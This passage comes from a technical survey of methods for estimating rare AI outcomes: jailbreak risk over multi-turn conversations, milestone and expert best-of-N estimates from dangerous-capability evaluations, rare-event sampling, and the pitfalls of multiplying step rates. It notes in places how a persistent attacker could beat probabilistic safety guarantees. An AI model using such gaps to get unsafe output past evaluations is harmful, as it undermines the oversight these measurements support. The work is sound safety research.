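| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

LLaMA-2 stayed safe in 22% of its 20-turn conversations, against a guarantee of 2%, so reading the guarantee as an estimate would overstate the risk. Multiplying observed rates would still overstate it here. If each block of five turns had the same 55% chance of staying safe, only 9% of 20-turn conversations would stay safe throughout. Conversations that stayed safe early on were evidently more likely to stay safe later.

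The guarantee is also limited to attackers who change a few characters in a reference message. It does not cover the attack in the table, which works through the meaning of the conversation. The researchers estimated the worst cases from samples. Each reply is scored only as safe or unsafe, so a minor lapse counts the same as a complete set of harmful instructions.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treat the whole conversation as one observation instead of multiplying across turns. They define probability distributions over sequences of questions, sample conversations from each, and put a confidence interval on the share that produce a catastrophic response. If 3 of 100 sampled conversations produce one, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. One of the distributions approximates a bad actor who steers the conversation towards a harmful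 answer, according to a plain-language account with the same title. Each interval applies only to its own distribution, so it could be far too low for an attacker who asks different questions.

A different approach is to count how many responses a model gives before the first unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts a lower limit on this number for each prompt. If the chance of an unsafe response is one in a million, ten tries will almost never produce one, so the evaluator usually learns only that the first unsafe response comes after the tenth. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the statistical methods those researchers use.

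They can set the limits so that, for about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted. This works even if each response depends on earlier ones, as it does when a user keeps revising a request. But the new prompts must come from the same distribution as those used to calibrate the method. The 90% is also an average over prompts, so a malicious user who looks for the exceptions could get an unsafe response much sooner than predicted.

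## Estimating whole-task success from milestones

Measuring a rare success by making full runs is expensive. If each run succeeds with probability p, an evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success, and there is still a 37% chance that 1/p runs produce none. Estimating the rate accurately takes far more. After N runs, the standard error as a fraction of the true rate is roughly

1 / √(Np)

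so bringing it down to 10% takes about 100/p runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which needs about ten million samples at this precision. Nobody could afford that on a task where a single run uses millions of tokens.

Even a few hundred runs can give a misleading estimate of the success rate. For one kind of task in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an audit of tasks for tool-using agents, the exact chance of success was 1 in 70, but 256 independent tries produced no successes. The chance of getting no successes in that many tries is about 2.5%. Resampling the results, a common way to calculate a margin of error, doesn't help here because every resample also contains only failures.

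Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method estimates the success rate at each stage of the task separately. Expert best-of-N measures how much help a human expert has to give the model. Højmark and colleagues then tested both methods on tasks where they could also measure the success rate directly.

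### The milestone method

The evaluator lists, in order, the milestones a model has to pass and uses prepared starts to estimate the conditional step rate at each one. Multiplying these rates, following the chain rule, gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

DeepMind ran each milestone ten times when it tested whether models could do things like set up their own infrastructure and acquire resources. It combined the results with a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Under that assumption, s successes in n runs give an average estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2), so ten failures in ten runs count as 1/12 instead of zero. The method could therefore give a nonzero estimate even for a task that the models failed in every run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues later reanalysed this record of failures.

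Milestones help when a model rarely completes the whole task. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a conditional step rate of 20%. The model would complete about 1 full run in 625, so there is an 85% chance that 100 full runs would all fail. Only about 1 run in 125 would reach the last milestone. If the evaluator instead makes 100 prepared starts at each milestone, the model should pass each one about 20 times.

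Højmark and colleagues prove that, with N samples per milestone, the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than an estimate from N full runs. Dividing both variances by the square of the true probability makes them easy to compare:

full runs: (1/p − 1) / N

milestones: approximately [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + …] / N

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the conditional step rates, and p is their product. In the example, the formulas give 624/100 for full runs and 16/100 for milestones. The standard error is therefore about 250% of the true rate with full runs and 40% with milestones. (The milestone formula leaves out some small terms, which raise the 40% to 41%. The inequality still holds when they are included.)

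This comparison slightly overstates the milestone method's advantage, because most full runs in the example stop early. A full run makes 1.25 step attempts on average, so the 400 step attempts in the milestone test would be enough for about 320 full runs. Those runs would still have a 60% chance of producing no success, and their standard error would be about 140%.

Most of the benefit of dividing a task comes from the first few milestones. If the evaluator divides the same task into equally hard milestones and makes 100 prepared starts at each, the standard error is 73% with 2 milestones, 41% with 4, 32% with 8 and 29% with 16.

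### Subset simulation

Engineers were already using a similar method to estimate how often structures fail. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Zuev (2015) explains that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation for structures such as tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique, multilevel splitting.

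Suppose a building fails if it sways by more than a metre. Very few simulated earthquakes cause that, but perhaps a tenth make it sway by more than 30 centimetres. An engineer keeps those and makes small random changes to them, producing a new set of earthquakes that all cause more than 30 centimetres of sway. Perhaps a tenth of the new set cause more than 50 centimetres. The engineer repeats the process until the level reaches a metre, then multiplies the shares together to estimate the chance of failure. The simulation results determine the levels, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

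If a tenth of the samples pass each level, estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes five levels. Wang and colleagues estimate that this requires about 100,000 samples in total, compared with ten million for direct sampling.

Like subset simulation, the milestone method multiplies conditional probabilities, but Højmark and colleagues point out that the two methods get their starting points differently. Subset simulation generates new samples at each level using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the milestone method, the evaluator starts the model from a human-written solution or from earlier runs that passed the previous milestone.

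A building can't sway by a metre without first swaying by 50 centimetres, so every failure passes through every level. But a model may be able to finish a task without passing the second milestone on the evaluator's list, and the milestone method leaves out such runs.

### Expert best-of-N

DeepMind proposed expert best-of-N for tasks that a model could not solve even with milestones. At each turn, the evaluator samples N actions from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress, and the run continues from there.

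A pick further down the list means that the expert gave more help. The method measures this help in bits, a unit of information, and a pick at rank i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. Converting the bits to a probability gives a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)), and the estimate for the whole task is the product of these factors:

P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

Picks at ranks 1, 2 and 3 give factors of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. A run with picks at ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 therefore gets an estimate of 1/288. The factors for all ranks add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over ranks, but that distribution need not match how often the model's own actions would succeed.

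Each factor is at most 1/2, even if every action on the list would have worked. Ten first-ranked picks give 1/1024, so a model that would always finish the task without help gets an estimate of about 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues show that no conversion formula can fix this. Adding a trivial step to the end of an easy task, such as printing a line of text after fixing a bug, barely changes the true success rate but cuts the estimate by at least half. With enough trivial steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so any formula that converts bits into a success rate gives both tasks the same estimate, even though their true success rates differ.

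The method resembles importance sampling, a statistical technique in which a researcher makes a rare event more common and then adjusts the estimate to compensate. The correct adjustment factor for an action is its probability under the model's normal behaviour divided by its probability when the expert is choosing. If nearly every sampled action makes progress, that ratio should be close to 1.

The estimate can also be too high at a difficult step. Suppose only 1% of the model's actions there are useful. With 16 samples, the expert will find a useful action in about 15% of runs. If that action is equally likely to appear at any rank, the average factor in those runs is about 6%, six times the true rate. Counting the other 85% of runs as zero would bring the average back to about 1%, but Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out because a zero would correspond to an infinite number of bits.

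### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the result of the previous one, a structure that should suit the milestone method. Four came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In another task, the model followed a trail of text files, each containing a puzzle that led to the next. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the model submitted an answer at each one.

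The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and took 100 samples per milestone. For every milestone after the first, they started the model from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone. For expert best-of-N, they used three runs per task, with 16 sampled actions at each turn.

The full runs were graded in two ways. "Idealised" grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, while "outcome-based" grading depended only on the final answer. The "upper limit" in the table is the top of the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate.

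| Task | Success rate, idealised | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success rate, outcome-based | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Secret santa | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% | 1.7% |
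| Collatz sequence | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under idealised grading, the milestone estimates closely matched the success rates measured in full runs, as the chain rule predicts. The measured rate was outside the estimated interval for only one task, "agent script", and that miss is weak evidence against the method. The model succeeded in one of 100 runs, and even if its true success rate were 0.3%, the interval's upper limit, there would be a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 runs.

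Under outcome-based grading, the measured rate was above the upper limit for seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses, "marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence", are small enough to be sampling error in the full runs, but the other five are harder to attribute to it. On "freon volume", for example, the milestone method gave 56% for a task that the model got right 91% of the time.

Both grading rules used the same 100 runs, so the difference between their results shows exactly how many successes the milestone list missed. On "freon volume" and "scavenger hunt", 33 runs ended with the right answer without passing every milestone as listed, which is more than a third of the successes on each task.

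Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. "Double then double", in which the model only has to submit 1 and keep doubling it, got an estimate of 0.4% (1/256, the result of eight first-ranked picks). The estimates also failed to put the tasks in a sensible order, since "freon volume" got a lower estimate than "agent script", which the model almost never solved.

Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 25%, so an evaluator could have measured them with full runs. The milestone method is meant for tasks where success is rare, and only "agent script" resembles one. Its outcome-based success rate was about 30 times the estimate. If the true rate were at the upper limit of 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 runs would happen less than 1% of the time. This is a serious error, but it comes from a single task and a model that was already old.

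### Why a product of milestones can be wrong

The estimates were low mainly because the models could succeed at a task without passing its milestones. On one maths problem, the milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another task, a model that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess the answer, because there were only 12 possibilities. Sometimes a model did the work for a milestone but did not submit it or used the wrong format.

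These cases don't all show the same level of ability. An unusual choice of units is legitimate, a lucky guess may not work on a harder task, and a missing submission is only a recording problem. But all three lower the milestone estimate without making the final answer wrong.

Some tasks leave little room for this error. In one DeepMind task, the model had to set up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, in that order. Another required the model to sign up for an online service and then install a software library, although it could have done these in either order. Open-ended tasks usually allow many more variations, so the method is likely to miss more of the successes on realistic attacks than it did on these ten short tasks.

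Prepared starts cause a different error, which can go in either direction. In the "agent script" task, only seven of 100 samples passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions to be poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The rate in full runs with idealised grading was 1%, so the first estimate was too low and the second too high.

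The estimate is also less certain than it looks because it relies on only seven solutions. The evaluator can start the model from them 100 times, but if all seven share a weakness, running more samples from them won't reveal it. The interval around the milestone estimate is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 100 samples were independent.

A clean start can raise success rates considerably on longer tasks too. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes results from ChainSWE, which tests coding agents on chains of related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Multiplying rates from clean starts would therefore overstate how often an agent fixes a whole chain.

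Peng and colleagues also warn that a valid solution to one stage may not fit the prepared state for the next. For example, an agent might organise a database sensibly but differently from the reference solution. If the next stage starts from the reference version, the two success rates apply to different projects, and their product may not be the probability of anything an agent could do in a single run. The success rate on full runs can also be higher than the product if the agent goes back to fix an earlier mistake, or if success at different steps is positively correlated.

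A model's true success rate can therefore be higher than its milestone estimate. If the starts come from the model's own successful runs and there are enough of them, the estimate is roughly a lower limit, because it leaves out every other route. If the starts come from a human-written solution, the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Sampling methods that keep other routes

The researchers first tried to fix expert best-of-N by changing what the expert records. In a variant called the expert completion ratio, the expert counts how many of the sampled actions would make progress, then continues from the best one. If seven of ten would help, the factor is about 0.7. This variant estimated a success rate of 98% for "double then double", close to the true 96%, but only 24% for "freon volume", where the true rate was 91%. It still assumes that every action the expert rejects would have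 led to failure.

Højmark and colleagues recommend that evaluators look to the wider field of rare-event sampling for methods such as weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from physical simulation. The evaluator pauses a group of runs partway through, copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. Each run carries a weight that corrects for the copying.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, only five have made visible progress. The evaluator replaces these five with ten copies of each and keeps a random 50 of the other 95. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 50 promising runs now have a weight of 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 each, and the 50 others have a weight of 0.95 / 50 = 0.019 each. All 100 runs then continue. If ten promising runs succeed and none of the others do, the estimated success rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. If one of the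 others also succeeds in an unexpected way, it adds 0.019 and the estimate becomes 2.9%.

The evaluator could use milestones to decide which runs look promising, but a run that skips a milestone can still count as a success. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator groups the runs. A bad list of milestones doesn't systematically lower the estimate, but it does make it less precise, sometimes much less precise. In the example, one unexpected success nearly triples the estimate.

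Liu and colleagues tried the method on text generation. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. With that many, direct sampling would usually find no toxic continuations. The best results came from grouping unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Over 40 repeats, one version of this grouping gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping needed more than five times as many.

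Other researchers have used importance sampling, which also makes the rare event more common, but by changing the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to steer a model's internal activity towards harmful outputs and then correct for the steering. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead. They tested events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the cost of the adjustment. Its errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

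Methods that select promising runs need a measure of progress. The ideal measure would be the probability that a partial run will eventually succeed, but Yang and colleagues note that, at the start of a run, this probability is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which also depends on a score to set its levels.

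Wang and colleagues measure progress in a subset simulation by how similar a model's internal activity is to labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, instead of writing a score by hand. On jailbreak attempts, their estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This method would be hard to apply to a task that no model has completed, because there would be no successful runs to label.

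None of these experiments estimated how often an agent completes a long task. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still in its infancy. The closest method is in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which copies and drops partial agent runs according to their weights, but it does this to imitate the effects of further training, not to measure a success rate.

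These methods would be difficult to extend from text to agents. To copy a half-finished attack on a simulated network, an evaluator has to copy the state of every machine on the network as well as the model's transcript. Importance sampling corrects its estimate by multiplying together one ratio for every token the model writes, so small differences compound over a long run.

When successes are rare, a method that is correct on average can still be wrong most of the time. Direct sampling is unbiased, but in the four-milestone example, 85% of evaluators who made 100 full runs would report a success rate of zero, and the others would report at least six times the true rate. Weighted ensemble sampling is also unbiased, and it reduces this problem without removing it. In the story experiment, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the probability being estimated, so an evaluator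 who saw one low estimate would have to repeat the whole procedure before relying on it.

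## When multiplying step rates gives the wrong answer

Testing each step separately and multiplying the rates is much easier than using milestones or rare-event sampling. But the product is reliable only if the steps are independent. When they aren't, the product can be much too high or much too low, and the separate rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Four versions of a five-step task

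Suppose a model succeeds at each of five steps half the time when the evaluator tests them separately. Multiplying gives 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Now suppose that half of all runs are strong and half are weak, perhaps because the model picks a good or a bad approach at the start. Each step succeeds 90% of the time in a strong run and 10% of the time in a weak one. A separate test of one step is equally likely to draw either kind, so every isolated step rate is still 50%. But the end-to-end success rate is

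½ × 0.9^5 + ½ × 0.1^5 = 30%

The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that the run is a strong one, so the conditional step rates are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. Failures are also concentrated in the weak runs, which would almost never have succeeded anyway. If the model attempted all five steps in each of 100 runs, about 250 of the 500 attempts would fail, whether or not the steps were independent. With strong and weak runs, about 225 of those failures would be in the weak runs.

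The product can also be too high. Suppose a model succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time when the evaluator starts each step from tidy, prepared work. Multiplying these rates gives 59%. But if the model succeeds at steps two to five only 60% of the time when it continues from its own earlier work, the true success rate is 0.9 × 0.6^4, or 12%. And if the whole task has one shared budget that covers only three steps, no run can finish.

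| Case | Isolated step rate | Product | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Half the runs strong, half weak | 50% | 3% | 30% |
| Later steps harder from the model's own work | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| Shared budget covers three steps | 90% | 59% | 0% |

If isolated step rates still hold during a full run, the chance of completing every step can't be higher than the lowest step rate or, by the union bound, lower than 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. Five steps at 50% therefore allow anything from 0% to 50%, and five steps at 90% allow anything from 50% to 90%. The last two cases in the table are below 50%, so the step rates must have fallen during the run. This check is useful only for short tasks, because twenty steps at 90% allow anything from 0% to 90%.

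Multiplying an agent's own confidence estimates can also give the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that even if the probabilities an agent gives for each step are perfectly calibrated, their product can misstate the chance that the whole task succeeds. In one example the product is 25% and the true chance of success is zero, which can happen if two steps each succeed half the time but never succeed together.

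Peng and colleagues recommend using the product of the step rates as a null model. The evaluator calculates it before the full runs, then measures how far the real success rate differs from it. The difference doesn't identify a cause, and they want further experiments before anyone claims one.

### A chain of 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models' success rates on isolated subtasks with their success on chains of up to 20 subtasks. The tasks involve APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The researchers, who work for the software company Postman, generated 13 simulated services, which they call worlds, most with a sequence of 20 subtasks. Each subtask also exists as a separate task. In one subtask, a request for a sensor reading fails because the login token has expired, and the model has to renew the token and fetch the reading.

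The models passed 92.9% of the isolated subtasks and 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains. Multiplying the pass rates for isolated subtasks predicted only 41.4% for the chains. Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model in each world, so differences between models or worlds can't explain the gap. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, and the gap grew as the chains got longer.

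Some of the gap comes from the grading. The product estimates how often a model would pass all 20 subtasks, each with its own checks. The score for a chain depends only on the final answer, the final state of the simulated service, and any earlier results that later subtasks need. The chains are designed so that few subtasks depend on earlier ones. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so models often reached the goal without working through the whole list. Like the milestone method, the product doesn't count these successes.

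Wan and colleagues think correlation also contributes, because a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too, but they did not measure the two effects separately. Grading all 20 subtasks within each full run would show how much of the 33-point gap remains when both figures describe the same event.

The 74.4% average, from 855 runs across nine worlds, also hides large differences between worlds. The models succeeded only 4% and 18% of the time in two worlds, and about 92% of the time in the other seven. In 77% of the 219 failed runs, the model left the service in the correct final state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Someone who wanted only the change in the service would count those runs as successes.

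The nine worlds exclude two in which no model completed the 20-subtask chain. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. In those two worlds, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions to the model didn't mention. A reference solution passed, so the chains could be completed, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the instructions or because they lacked the ability. Either way, the result depends heavily on how many intermediate steps the grader enforces.

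The tasks are synthetic and harmless, and they come from one company. Models from a single family generated the worlds and checked that the subtasks were solvable. The benchmark shows that multiplying step rates can give a badly wrong answer on long tasks, but the error could be much smaller for an attack in which every step is necessary.

Wan and colleagues also ran every task five times, including the separate subtasks and shorter chains. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, a spread of seven points, while the share that it solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44. A malicious user who can start again after a failure would have found the weakest model nearly as useful as the strongest on these tasks.

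### Results below the product

Success that falls steeply with length can still be consistent with independent steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success first drops below a level s when the number of steps reaches

ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up

When step rates are multiplied, the success rate for the whole task falls below 50% at 7 steps if each step succeeds 90% of the time, at 14 steps if each succeeds 95% of the time, and at 69 steps if each succeeds 99% of the time. A shortfall means that actual success falls faster than this.

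*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a case where multiplying step rates overestimated a model's success. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, which they grouped by how long they expected a person to take. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, which take up to five minutes. The paper treats a long task, which takes 30 minutes to two hours, as equivalent to four short ones. This predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks, but the model achieved 22.2%.

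They attribute the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, since a model that makes a mistake tends to persist in it, but positive correlation raises the chance of completing every step if the step rates stay the same. Persistent errors collect in runs that have already failed and leave more of the other runs free of errors, as in the example with strong and weak runs. A shortfall therefore means that either the conditional step rates fall below the isolated ones or the long tasks contain more or harder steps than the prediction allows for.

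The second explanation is enough here. Even the shortest long task takes six times as long as the longest short task, so the predicted success rate is 0.758^6, or 19%, below the 22.2% the model achieved. Eight of the other nine models also do better than the fourfold rule predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, succeeded on 62.6% of the long tasks against a prediction of 30%. Qwen3 30B itself did better on tasks of two hours or more, succeeding on 34.3% of them. Those tasks take at least 24 times as long as the short ones, so the predicted rate is about 0.1%.

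In this benchmark, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

They also point to runs that end before the model completes the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But every task has three to six subtasks regardless of its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is probably much larger than that of a five-minute task. We would expect harder subtasks to produce this increase even without persistent errors.

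Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on synthetic tasks. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the chance of failure rises as a run continues.

The average appears to include steps that the models took after a run had already gone wrong, so it isn't a conditional step rate. Such an average can fall even if the conditional rate never changes. Suppose a model has a conditional step rate of 90% throughout a nine-step run and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Its average accuracy would be 81% over the first three steps and 43% over the last three. Mittal reports that models rarely recovered from an error, which could explain much of the fall from 0.58 to 0.44.

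Another of Mittal's results is stronger evidence of a real shortfall. In one task, the model has to inspect each link in a hidden chain to find the next. A chain of 16 links is like two chains of 8, so if the conditional step rate were constant, the success rate on 16 links would be the square of the rate on 8.

| Model | Success on 8 links | Predicted for 16 links | Observed on 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
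| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

If Qwen2.5-72B got through the first eight links of the longer chain 87% of the time, it completed the second eight in only about 15% of the runs that reached them. A difference in difficulty between links can't easily explain this, because every link requires the same kind of action. The rates are all multiples of about one fifteenth, which suggests that Mittal made around 15 runs for each figure. With that many runs, luck is an unlikely explanation for Qwen2.5-72B's result, though not for DeepSeek-V3's. Two weaker models did better on 16 links than on 8.

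Two other findings suggest why later steps might go worse. In 21% of all runs, a model produced output that the test software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. In a different set of tasks, success also fell faster with length when Mittal shortened the history given to the model. A model that loses track of its earlier work may do worse than one that starts each step from a clean summary, as in the 12% example.

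Mittal also projects success rates onto other benchmarks, using an average step rate of 0.61. The projection for an eight-step task is 42%, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could give a figure like 42%, because models that complete nearly every step correctly would keep the average high. But the paper describes using the mean rate, so its projections aren't reliable.

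### Does a model have a half-life?

The same question arises for METR's time horizons, because it isn't obvious that a model will treat a two-hour task like two one-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the human time for the task, then

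P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

T is therefore a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents may be bad at recovering from mistakes. The half-life model makes the same independence assumption as multiplying step rates, but applies it to minutes instead of steps.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

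horizon at p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that across models the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, more than the roughly threefold difference expected with a constant failure rate.

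People depart from the formula much further. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

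P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, and seems to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The difference is large for tasks well beyond a model's horizon. For a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant rate predicts success 0.4% of the time, while a k of 0.6 predicts 9%. An evaluator who used the constant rate for a long attack could therefore understate the chance of success more than 20-fold. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the constant rate would overstate the chance of success.

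The failure rate can fall across a whole set of tasks without falling within any one task. Ord had already pointed this out in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half 15 minutes. The average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict only 4% at four hours. The actual average is higher because nearly all the successes at four hours come from the easier kind of task.

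*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations. A curve of the kind METR fits, with a β of 1 or less, could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, some high and some low, or it could come from tasks in which the failure rate rises during the task.

Zhao's test uses repeated runs to check whether the failure rate rises with task length. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success more than repeating the task does, so the failure rate rises with length. The test requires, among other things, that the runs are independent once the task is fixed and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length.

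Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval pointed to a falling rate. In the older release, the intervals for the five most capable models all pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, nine out of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test's assumptions can't be verified from the data.

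Even if the rising failure rate is real, it could mean either that models become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or that longer tasks get harder for models faster than the time humans need would suggest. Zhao proposes running models on several lengths of the same task to find out which is right. Until someone does that for dangerous tasks, neither the constant rate nor the Weibull curve is a safe way to extrapolate from short tasks to a long one.

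### Recovery from mistakes

Multiplying step rates counts every failed step as final. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, this gives a 59% chance of completing five steps. But if the model repairs half of its failures before they matter, the step rate rises to 95% and the chance of completing all five rises to 77%.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in 2,518 runs, mostly of software engineering and computer use. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and the researchers counted a recovery if the model still solved the task. Models recovered in 30.5% of those runs.

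The results depended heavily on the environment. In software engineering, models overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks, because nothing showed whether a repair had worked.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was correct, compared with 40.4% when the previous step was wrong. The table shows three ways of using these rates to estimate success on a run of average length.

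| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Estimate from average step accuracy | 25% | 2% |
| Estimated chance of no mistakes | 43% | 17% |
| Estimate including recovery | 84% | 32% |

The two error rates imply a long-run average step accuracy of about 95% for software and 89% for computer use, and the first estimate multiplies this accuracy across the steps. The second multiplies the chance that a step is correct when the previous step was correct. It is higher because more runs have no mistakes when mistakes cluster. The third also counts runs that recover from mistakes.

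These estimates are only illustrations. They assume that every run without a mistake succeeds, although Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs. Mistakes may cluster because one leads to another, or because a difficult task can produce many unrelated mistakes. Still, the software figures show that an average step accuracy of 95% is compatible with either a low or a high success rate on the whole task.

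*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports less recovery from errors. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the original error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. They flagged a problem in 31% of the runs and never removed the error. The sample can show how recovery fails, but it can't show how often, because it excludes every run in which an agent recovered and finished the task. A language model also did the annotation, and it marked fewer than half of its records as high confidence.

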